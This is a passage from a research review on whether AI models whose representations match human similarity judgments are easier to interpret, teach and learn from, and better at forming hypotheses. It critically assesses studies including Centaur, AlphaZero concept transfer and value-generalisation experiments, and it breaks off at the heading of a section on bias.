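Here $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the two representations, and a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. If $A_c$ were the identity matrix, the formula would give ordinary cosine similarity. Otherwise $A_c$ gives some features more weight, such as those that indicate animals when the context is a deer. Across six models, including three retrained with AligNet, this context-dependent similarity predicted human choices 7 to 10 percentage points better than a version that ignored context. For the AligNet version of DINOv2, for example, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%.

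The way Born and colleagues built the test probably explains some of this gain. Participants originally saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into odd-one-out questions by combining the two chosen pictures with one the participant had passed over, and they used the central picture as the context. A model that ignored the context therefore lacked information that the participants had used. The study did not test whether context-dependent similarity improves learning or robustness.

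## Experiments on how well people and models understand each other

A model that groups things as people do might be easier for them to understand and might learn more easily from what they tell it. Researchers have tested these ideas, mostly in small experiments, by asking people to interpret models' features, by having machines teach people, and by simulating learners that work out what people value.

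### What people make of a model's features

In this research, a *feature* is a pattern in a model's internal activity that responds to something in an image, such as a dog's ear or a striped texture. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network learns to rebuild the model's activity by combining only a few patterns at a time from a large dictionary. Each pattern then tends to stand for one thing.

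Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used this method on six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from category labels. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are *foundation models*, which learn from very large image collections and serve many purposes. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers picked the three features that contributed most to a model's classification. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it responded, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

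Earlier studies showed people images that activated a feature and images that did not, then asked which of two other images activated it. Colin and colleagues found that people could answer correctly by ruling out the wrong image. When they replaced the activating examples with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. Subtracting these baselines reversed the two models' ranking. The clicking task avoids this problem because it has no wrong option to rule out.

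| Model | Location score | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

A location score of 50 means clicking where the feature's activity is average for the image, and 100 means clicking on its peak. Plausibility is CLIP's estimate of how well a description fits the photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. ViT-B also scored higher than SigLIP under six other scoring models. People understood ViT-B's features better than those of any foundation model. A model's accuracy at classifying or segmenting images did not significantly predict how well people understood it. The best predictor was how concentrated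 a feature's activity was in one part of the image, which makes sense because a small active region gives people something definite to point at and name.

Agreement with human similarity judgments on broad distinctions, measured on THINGS, correlated at 0.84 with the location score and at 0.85 with both measures of the descriptions. Agreement on fine distinctions had no significant relationship with any of the three, and neither did attending to the same parts of an image as people do. Colin and colleagues suggest that people find a feature easier to understand if it follows the broad categories they already use.

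With only six models, this is weak evidence. The correlations with coarse triplets from the Levels dataset were 0.71, 0.6 and 0.6, and none was significant. The researchers compared six measures of alignment with three measures of interpretability, which gave 18 correlations. Only the three for THINGS were significant at the 5% level, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests. The paper describes the figures as rank correlations, but two rankings of six models without ties can't correlate at 0.84 or 0.85. The nearest possible values are 0.83 and 0.89, and a correlation at least as strong as 0.83, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

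Baseline scores from the AligNet experiments are also hard to reconcile with the pattern. Before retraining, DINOv2 matched people on coarse Levels triplets more often than a SigLIP model did, and a ViT-B trained on category labels did worst of the three. This ranking is close to the reverse of the ranking by how well people understood the models' features. The two teams may have used different versions of the models or different layers, but if that explains the mismatch, the relationship depends heavily on such choices.

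ViT-S and ViT-B might also have an advantage because they learned from ImageNet's category names, and the researchers used ImageNet photographs to find and test the features. Features that follow nameable categories would be easy to describe, whatever the model's similarity scores. Repeating the clicking task on a model before and after retraining it on human judgments would distinguish these explanations. Colin and colleagues suggest such training as a way to make models more interpretable but did not try it.

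### Feeling that one understands

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least on what they were. Only SigLIP's features received less plausible descriptions. Across the study, confidence was only weakly related to the plausibility of descriptions (0.34) and to agreement (0.30).

The plausibility of the descriptions of DINOv2's features was well above chance and only slightly below ViT-B's, so most of them weren't necessarily wrong. But people can easily misread a feature. Suppose it responds to shiny curved surfaces, and the nine photographs all happen to show cars. Someone might confidently write "car bonnet", then click on a dull bonnet in the next photograph instead of the polished kettle beside it.

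People may feel that they understand a model with human-like representations if its features remind them of familiar categories, even if they don't understand it. To support a claim that such a model is transparent, researchers therefore need to test whether people can predict what it will do. Even the clicking task tests this for only one feature at a time. Someone could locate every feature correctly and still not know how the model combines them into a decision. Colin and colleagues warn that interpretable features alone are not evidence that a model is safe.

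### Machines that teach people

In the grid experiment described earlier, Sucholutsky and colleagues had each machine teacher reveal the label of the item closest to a category's centre in the machine's own arrangement. That item could lie at the category's edge in the student's arrangement, where it was a poor guide to the rest of the category. Misalignment therefore harmed learning even when every label was correct, because it led the teacher to choose unhelpful examples.

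The items were either blank squares or stick-figure dinosaurs that varied in nine features, such as neck length. The categories filled either quadrants or columns of the grid. For each combination of items and category layout, the researchers tested six levels of alignment with 20 people each. With columns, accuracy correlated with alignment at 0.86 for the dinosaurs and 0.59 for the blank squares, but the second correlation is not significant with only six teachers. Some participants ignored the nearest label and filled the grid with a tile-like pattern.

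The experiment found that alignment can make up for a teacher's mistakes, but no participant had a teacher that made mistakes. The researchers changed some of the correct answers afterwards and re-marked the participants' work. This estimates how many answers would be wrong, but not how people would react to a mistaken teacher. A student who saw an odd label might distrust the teacher or misunderstand the whole category.

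Sucholutsky and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that an item's position on the grid captured how people represented it. Each person had a single lesson and could not ask questions. In longer lessons, students' representations can change, and people can sometimes learn new concepts.

Teaching a class is harder than teaching one student if the students represent things differently. In simulations, teachers that chose examples to suit their students did well with one student, but accuracy fell quickly as the class grew and then levelled off. The researchers also assigned 1,000 simulated students to teachers based on both alignment and error rates. In one set of simulations, average accuracy was 38%, compared with 37% when every student had the teacher with the fewest errors. The best possible assignment would have reached 43%. Considering alignment therefore added little on average,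 although the best students gained somewhat more.

### Learning what people value

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied teaching in the other direction, with machines learning from people's ratings. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as paying for a cup of coffee, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay a taxi driver. Twenty people rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and 200 others rated how similar the actions were to one another. The simulation then worked like this:

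1. The learner receives a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from a language model.
2. At each of 1,000 steps, it chooses one of ten available actions and receives the average human rating, plus some random noise, as its reward.
3. It uses the ratings so far to predict how people would rate similar actions.
4. After learning about 25 of the actions, it has to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

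An action with a rating below 50 counts as bad. The learner should ideally discover that stealing is bad from one or two minor thefts, without having to try every kind. Whether it can do so depends on its similarities. In one standard method, the predicted rating of a new action is

$$\hat{y} = k^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where *y* lists the ratings so far, *K* holds the similarities among the rated actions, and *k* holds the similarities between the new action and each rated one. Suppose the learner has tried two thefts, which people rated 10 and 20. Relative to a neutral rating of 50, these are −40 and −30. If the two thefts have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.75 to a new kind of theft, the formula gives

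$$\hat{y} = \frac{0.75 \times (-40 - 30)}{1 + 0.5} = -35$$

which is a predicted rating of 15. A learner that represented the new theft as barely related to the others, with a similarity of 0.15, would predict 43 and be much more likely to try it.

Wynn and colleagues prove, for simplified cases, that a learner's predictions get worse as its similarities depart from people's. They also show that errors in the similarities between new and old actions harm predictions more than errors in the similarities among old actions. They measure how bad a prediction is by its distance from the prediction of a learner with human similarities, so they assume that human similarities are a good guide to human ratings, which only an experiment can establish.

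The main experiment used similarities from 20 language models. Their correlation with people's similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so none of the models was very human-like. The researchers repeated the task for nine qualities besides morality. The table shows how strongly alignment correlated with the average rating of the chosen actions and with the number of bad actions chosen.

| Quality | Learning: average rating | Learning: bad actions | New actions: average rating | New actions: bad actions |
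|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
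| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More aligned learners did better on new actions for every quality except difficulty. The results during learning, when safety matters most, are less clear. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, more aligned learners took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that the aligned learners took far fewer of the worst ones. Their higher average ratings fit this explanation. But for qualities such as enjoyability and popularity, a "bad" action may just be dull or unpopular, so avoiding it has little to do with safety.

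The significance tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Among 20 models, a correlation of 0.36 would not be significant, yet Wynn and colleagues report tiny p-values for nearly all the results. They ran each model 100 times and appear to have counted each run as a separate data point.

A control experiment compared similarities from people with similarities based only on the length of each description. In 1,000 steps of learning, a learner took about 38 immoral actions with the human similarities and 594 with the length-based ones. In 1,000 steps with new actions, it took 18 and 438. When the reward was instead the length of the description, the length-based similarities worked better during learning. Human similarities are therefore useful for learning human values in particular, and are not simply better for every task.

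Wynn and colleagues also gradually blended each language model's similarities with people's, and performance improved on every measure. This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlations across models, because only the similarities changed. An earlier test with made-up ratings showed larger effects, but in that test the perfectly aligned learner's similarities came directly from the ratings it had to learn.

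The effect nearly disappeared when nine chat models from around 2024, including GPT-4o, chose the actions themselves. Most averaged less than one immoral action per run, and the correlation between alignment and average reward was only 0.1. These models had already learned a good deal about human morality in training, so they had little room to improve. A harder test might still show a difference.

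No person interacted with any of these learners. The ratings were averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States, who disagree with one another and with people elsewhere. Each action was a single sentence with no context or later consequences. The learner's only objective was high ratings, it couldn't get them by deceiving anyone, and its representations never changed. The simulation therefore shows that human-like similarities can help a learner work out what people approve of, but not that a model will act on this information when it has other goals.

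### Do shared concepts have to come before shared values?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems can't share values until they share the concepts people use to express them. Young children, for example, often think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult could therefore agree that everyone should get the same amount of juice but disagree about how much to pour into each glass.

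People and models can use the same words for different concepts. Rane and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist watching someone point at a rabbit and say "gavagai." The word could mean a rabbit, part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at more rabbits won't settle which. Similarly, an image model can learn to use the word "wolf" for pictures with snow in the background. Training on human feedback may not reveal such a problem, because people rate only the model's behavior.

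An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), makes the argument precise using *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine works out what someone wants from what they do. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building that she believes is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

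The usual method estimates only the person's rewards *R* from their path ζ. The alternative also estimates $\tilde{T}$, the person's own picture of which moves are possible:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Rane and colleagues tested both methods in simple mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some openings that a walker might not notice. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink, but only one of the three mazes had a route to it that didn't use the openings. The usual method confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly chose pink. When 100 people watched the same paths, 70% got the hardest case right, and 98% or 99% got each of the other three right. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the usual method's, but each correlation rests on only four cases.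 The instructions also told participants that some walkers miss the openings.

The paper gives a mathematical limit on the cost of ignoring the person's picture of the world, but the limit is too loose to apply to these mazes. It is

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, m$$

where *γ* is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, and *m* is the mismatch between the two pictures, from 0 to 2. If *γ* is 0.9 and *R*<sub>max</sub> is 1, the limit is 90*m*. But total rewards can't differ by more than 20 in that case, so the formula says nothing useful once *m* exceeds about 0.22. A single opening that the walker takes for a wall gives a mismatch of 2. The evidence that the loss is serious therefore comes from the simulations.

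The mazes also support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. A machine may need to *model* people's concepts to learn their values, but its own representations don't have to match theirs. The successful method kept an accurate map of the maze, including the openings, and inferred that the walker had missed them. If it had shared the walker's picture of the maze, it could not have told her about the shortcut. Likewise, an adult who knows that a child judges the amount of juice by its height can share it peacefully with the child without judging that way too.

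### Disagreeing about a thing and representing it differently

People can also agree on answers while representing the subject in different ways. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *divergence*, a difference between two judgments, from *misalignment*, a difference between the representations behind them. If one person thinks a claim has an 80% chance of being true and another thinks it has a 20% chance, their divergence is 0.6. Measuring misalignment takes many more judgments, such as each person's similarity ratings for a set of items.

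Early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted almost the same planetary positions as those who put the Sun there, even though their representations were very different. Conversely, two people may both believe that scientists developed a vaccine but disagree on whether it should be compulsory, because only one of them trusts scientists. A researcher who asked only about the vaccine's origin would find them perfectly aligned.

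This supports an objection to the claim that shared concepts must come first. If a model gives acceptable answers, its users may not care how it represents the question. Training on human feedback reduces divergence from human judgments, and it has produced useful models without first matching their representations to people's. Shared concepts also don't guarantee agreement. *Concept Alignment* acknowledges that people disagree strongly and sometimes violently about values despite having most concepts in common.

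The strength of this reply depends on how many situations the acceptable answers cover. The two astronomical models made the same predictions about most things people could see from Earth, but different ones about the cycles of Venus. A model with unusual concepts may likewise match people's answers on everything in its training and then differ in a new situation. Oktar and colleagues add that penalising every visible disagreement can make such a model harder to detect, because it removes the answers that would reveal the difference.

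The distinction also affects how to resolve a disagreement. More evidence won't help if both sides interpret it in their own terms. Geocentric and heliocentric astronomers both took the unchanging size of the stars as confirmation, the first because they thought the Earth stayed in the centre and the second because they thought the stars were very far away. People need a case where the two representations lead to different predictions, and finding one requires some idea of how the other side sees things. Even human tutors struggle to understand a student's view. Oktar and colleagues cite research in which tutors were better at spotting wrong facts than at noticing that a student's whole model of blood circulation left out the lungs.

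### Predicting how a trained value spreads

If representations shape behaviour in new situations, a model's internal arrangement of values should help predict what it learns from training on one of them. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open language models in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. For each of 49 of these values, they trained a separate copy of each model, then measured how the training changed that copy's support for all 66 values in situations where values conflicted.

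They score each change as a share of the largest change possible. If a model supports honesty in 60% of conflicts and training it on another value raises this to 80%, the score is 0.5, because support rose by 20 of a possible 40 points. A fall from 60% to 30%, which is 30 of a possible 60 points, scores −0.5.

Liu and colleagues represented a value as the difference between a model's average internal activity on responses that supported the value and its average activity on responses that opposed it. The more similar two values were by this measure before training, the more training on one increased support for the other, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation was only 0.05 when similarity was measured from written descriptions of the values. Comparing the text of example responses worked considerably better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as comparing the model's activity.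 So the advantage over descriptions came partly from using example responses and partly from using the model's activity rather than the text.

The finding also held for robustness. Liu and colleagues trained versions of one model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that went against those values into each version's conversations. Versions were more likely to return to their trained values when the internal representations of those values were more similar to each other (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict this.

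These results support the view that internal representations affect what a model does in situations outside its training, although a correlation of 0.45 leaves much unexplained. They don't show that human-like representations would produce better behaviour, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the models with people. A mismatch between a model's representations and people's could still matter. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. If a model represents empathy as close to agreeing with the user, while its trainers think of the two as separate, training could have effects the trainers don't expect. Researchers could collect people's similarity judgments for the same 66 values and test whether training has fewer unexpected effects on models with more human-like representations.

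## Evidence on generating scientific hypotheses

Human-like models might help scientists form hypotheses about the mind and brain, or form better hypotheses about other subjects, such as materials and drugs. The first use is easier to believe because a model that resembles people is a model of what is being studied. The second also requires that human ways of organising the world suit the problem.

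### Centaur and human choices

The most prominent evidence about the mind comes from Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Centaur*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions and then everything one participant saw and did. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these transcripts.

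They held back 10% of the participants for testing and also tested on some experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows their published scores converted into the average probability (geometric mean) that each model assigned to participants' actual responses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
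| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The third row exaggerates its advantage, because the cognitive model there used settings from a two-option task. That model did little better than guessing, which would score 33%.

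Binz and colleagues also gave Centaur its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. In one task, it explored uncertain options about as much as people do. In another, it reproduced the range of strategies that participants used, not only the average.

Training on human choices brought Centaur's representations somewhat closer to brain activity. In scans of 94 people doing a learning task, Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. For five people reading sentences, the correlation rose by only about 0.007. Both tests predicted brain activity from the model's internal activity, so they can't show how many of Centaur's features the brain lacks.

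### From predictions to a theory

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to look for a theory of how people choose between two products that four experts have rated. The experts' reliability ranges from 90% down to 60%. Earlier researchers had considered three strategies: weighting each approval by the expert's reliability, counting approvals, and "take-the-best", which follows the most reliable expert who prefers one product. The search for a better theory had four steps:

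1. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the choices. It suggested that people count approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
2. They turned this into a formula and scored it by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises both poor predictions and extra adjustable parameters. The formula scored 181.7, better than the three older strategies but far worse than Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better).
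3. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals, but a more reliable expert had approved it.
4. They replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of counting and take-the-best. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

This method is called *scientific regret minimisation*. No theory can predict a choice that someone made by accident, so a researcher who studies all of a theory's errors will waste time on noise. Researchers can use Centaur to find the errors that a better theory could fix. They would normally have to train a separate network on a very large dataset to do this, but this study had fewer than 100 participants.

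The final formula gives the four experts these weights:

$$\sigma\,(1,\ 0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.125) + (1-\sigma)\,(1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1)$$

where σ is between 0 (pure counting) and 1 (pure take-the-best) and can differ between participants. Suppose the most reliable expert approves only of product A, and the two least reliable approve only of product B. A then scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so someone with a σ above about 0.62 will tend to choose A.

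Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules instead of weighing all the evidence. But the formula is a weighted sum of all four ratings. If σ is 0.3, the weights are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74, close to the older strategy's rescaled reliability weights of 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67. The better fit could therefore mean that people mix two rules, or that they weigh all the ratings but differ in how much they trust the best expert. Centaur helped find a formula that predicts well, but it did not help decide between these explanations.

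Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. A language model repeatedly rewrote the formula after seeing the choices that Centaur predicted better. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7 and the best was 71.7. The researchers did not report results without Centaur's guidance, so it is unclear how much Centaur contributed.

### Does Centaur predict choices for the right reasons?

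*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) questions whether Centaur uses the task it is given. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports that Centaur still did much better than cognitive models when the instructions lacked crucial information.

Liu and Ding altered the text of the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always press J, or deleted everything except the participant's key presses. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when only the key presses remained, but it always did worse than with the original text.

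The third condition is the most revealing, because a list of key presses contains no information about the task. Centaur probably relied on patterns such as a tendency to repeat or alternate keys. These may be real human habits, but they are not what a theory of learning or judgment is meant to explain. The instruction to press J is weaker evidence of a flaw, because the participants never received it and often pressed other keys. A good predictor of their choices should therefore ignore it.

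Other critics tested whether Centaur has human limits. Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that nobody has tested Centaur severely enough and that predicting behavior successfully doesn't mean explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur can't lead to a theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanisms.

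Binz accepts part of this. He told Zimmer (2025) of *The New York Times* that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, but he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's creators about a later critical study, but they had not responded by publication. The objection about mechanisms is weaker against regret minimisation, where the theory is a short formula and Centaur only helps to find it.

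### Theories found on simulated people

A theory found with Centaur's help could describe Centaur better than it describes people. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Three of them had helped create Centaur, and Strittmatter had co-written a critical evaluation of it, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025).

They again studied choices between two products, but each product now had up to five numerical scores. An automated system started with two theories, take-the-best and "tallying", which counts the scores on which each product is better. In each of 25 rounds, AI agents designed experiments for which the two current theories predicted different choices, Centaur simulated the participants, and an agent rewrote the theory that predicted Centaur's choices less well.

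The researchers then tested the final theories on ten experiments with people. The errors below are for the share of people choosing a given product, and the last column is the square root of the average squared error.

| Theory | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| First theory found on Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Second theory found on Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Take-the-best | 0.110 | 33 points |
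| Tallying | 0.161 | 40 points |
| Each of two theories found on people | 0.018 | 13 points |

In the first theory, people check the scores in order of reliability and may stop at one that shows a large relative difference. If they don't stop, they choose by a weighted sum. This theory did almost as well as those the same system derived from human data, even though that data came from these ten experiments.

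This is good evidence that theories found using Centaur can apply to people, at least in tasks close to its training data. The evidence that this worked because Centaur resembles people is weaker. Take-the-best and tallying ignore the size of differences, so they were easy to beat on numerical scores. The agents that wrote the theories ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training may have covered a good deal of psychology. Running the same search on unmodified Llama would show how much the human data added, but Jagadish and colleagues did not report doing this.

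They argue that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, because it only has to reproduce the patterns that distinguish the competing theories. They recommend switching to human participants once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move far from Centaur's training data.

### Predicting where scientists will look

In other sciences, a model of people is no longer a model of the subject, but it can still model the scientists. Sourati and Evans (2023) did this in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*. They tried to predict which materials scientists would report as having a given property, such as ferroelectricity (electric polarisation that can be reversed). Their method works like this:

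1. Build a network in which each article links its authors to the materials and properties it mentions.
2. Start at a property, pick a random article that mentions it, then pick a random author or material from that article. Move to another article by that author or about that material, and repeat.
3. Treat each such path as a sentence, remove the authors' names, and train a standard word-embedding model on the paths. Items that often occur on the same paths get similar representations.
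4. Predict that the 50 materials most similar to the property will be the next discoveries.

A path can go from ferroelectricity to a scientist who studied it, and then to a material she used in unrelated work. That material ranks higher because she could connect it to ferroelectricity.

Sourati and Evans compared this method with a model trained on the text of abstracts. Using articles published before 2001, they predicted discoveries of energy-related materials up to 2018, and their predictions were correct about twice as often. For new uses of existing drugs, the improvement was 43%. For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the predicted treatments entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text model. (The paper calls this 350% to 400% higher, but it is 3.6 to 3.8 times as many.)

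Drugs enter trials because scientists consider them worth testing, so the COVID-19 result measures how well the model predicts scientists' decisions, not how well it predicts which drugs work. Information about scientists also explains only part of the improvement. For energy materials, the method still did substantially better than the text model when the paths skipped authors, perhaps because it left out vague words in the abstracts.

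The same network can be used to avoid scientists' usual choices. Sourati and Evans looked for "alien" hypotheses, which seem plausible from the literature but involve a material and a property that few scientists could connect. A setting β, from −1 to 1, controls how strongly the model favours distance from the scientists who study the property. At 0 it considers only plausibility, and at 1 only distance. A simple formula with these features is

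$$\text{score} = (1-|\beta|)\times\text{plausibility} + \beta\times\text{distance}$$

Suppose a familiar material has a plausibility of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has a plausibility of 0.8 and a distance of 0.9. The familiar material scores higher at β = 0 (0.9 to 0.8), but the unfamiliar one scores higher at β = 0.2 (0.82 to 0.74).

As β rose, scientists took longer to make the predicted discoveries, or did not make them during the period studied. Sourati and Evans judged the undiscovered predictions by theoretical scores, such as calculated electrical properties or how close a drug's targets are to a disease's proteins. They had such scores for about 45% of the properties. Average scores stayed high until β was nearly 0.4, although scientists' interest in the hypotheses fell at much lower values. The best balance was usually between 0.2 and 0.3, and in the cases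 examined the average score rose above that of published discoveries before declining.

No laboratory tested these hypotheses for the study, so the evidence for their value depends on how well the theoretical scores predict real results. If the scores are reliable, scientists are missing good ideas because they concentrate on familiar ones.

The network records who has worked on what, not which materials scientists consider similar, so it models scientists' attention rather than their representations. Two chemists could organise materials identically but be far apart in the network because they work on different problems. The study therefore supports using information about people in science, but it doesn't show that human-aligned models produce better hypotheses.

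### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

People may not be able to use a model's best ideas if those ideas depend on representations that people lack. Chess offers a way to test this, because AlphaZero plays better than any human and learned entirely by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its internal activity.

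Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. For each comparison, they searched for a direction *v* in its internal activity such that

$$v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-}$$

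at every step *t*, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activity for the preferred sequence and $z_t^{-}$ the activity for a worse one. They chose a *v* with as few non-zero entries as possible, so that it would capture one idea.

Two filters then narrowed down the candidate concepts. The first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples, and it removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept concepts that AlphaZero's own games could account for better than human games could, and it removed 27.1% of the remainder. The second filter used AlphaZero's representations of both sets of games, so it measured what human play contains, not how grandmasters represent a position.

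Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to that square. This made a later queen sacrifice work. Grandmasters already knew each of these ideas, but not this way of combining them.

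The study had no control group that studied other strong but unrelated moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Even so, the results suggest that people can learn useful ideas from AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, without first making it more human-like. The researchers selected ideas that a learner could pick up and relied on the grandmasters' existing knowledge of chess.

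### Where human concepts do not fit

In protein folding or drug design, a useful model has to capture physical and chemical regularities, whether or not people find them natural. For example, dextromethorphan is a common cough medicine, while its mirror image, levomethorphan, is a strong opioid. Most people would say that drawings of the two molecules look almost identical, but the body's receptors respond to them very differently. A model trained to match people's judgments could miss this difference.

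Expert chemists would know to check for mirror images, so it matters whose judgments the model is aligned with. But experts' judgments can also reflect the gaps in knowledge that a new hypothesis is supposed to fill. A safer approach is to let the model learn from molecules and experiments, then translate its findings for people, much as Schut and colleagues did in chess. Human-like representations might help with the translation even if they would harm the search for hypotheses.

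Recent results in mathematics show how much a search can achieve without any test of alignment. In summer 2026, OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten problems that it said had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to the company's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model formalised them. The formal versions are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

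An AI system can therefore make discoveries before anyone has shown that its representations align with human ones. But the proofs can't show whether alignment matters, because nobody measured it in Astra. Astra learned from human writing and may organise mathematics much as mathematicians do.

Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can confirm a proof that nobody understands. A proposed drug has no such check, and trials are slow and expensive, so researchers need some understanding of why it might work before they test it. Understanding matters in mathematics too, starting with the choice of question, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong version of a problem. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős and had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated ambiguously.

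## Evidence on the transfer of human biases

Chemists' habits of classification could mislead a search for new drugs. A more serious worry is that people classify one another partly by stereotype, and a model trained to match human similarity judgments might learn these stereotypes too.

### How similarity judgments could carry a stereotype

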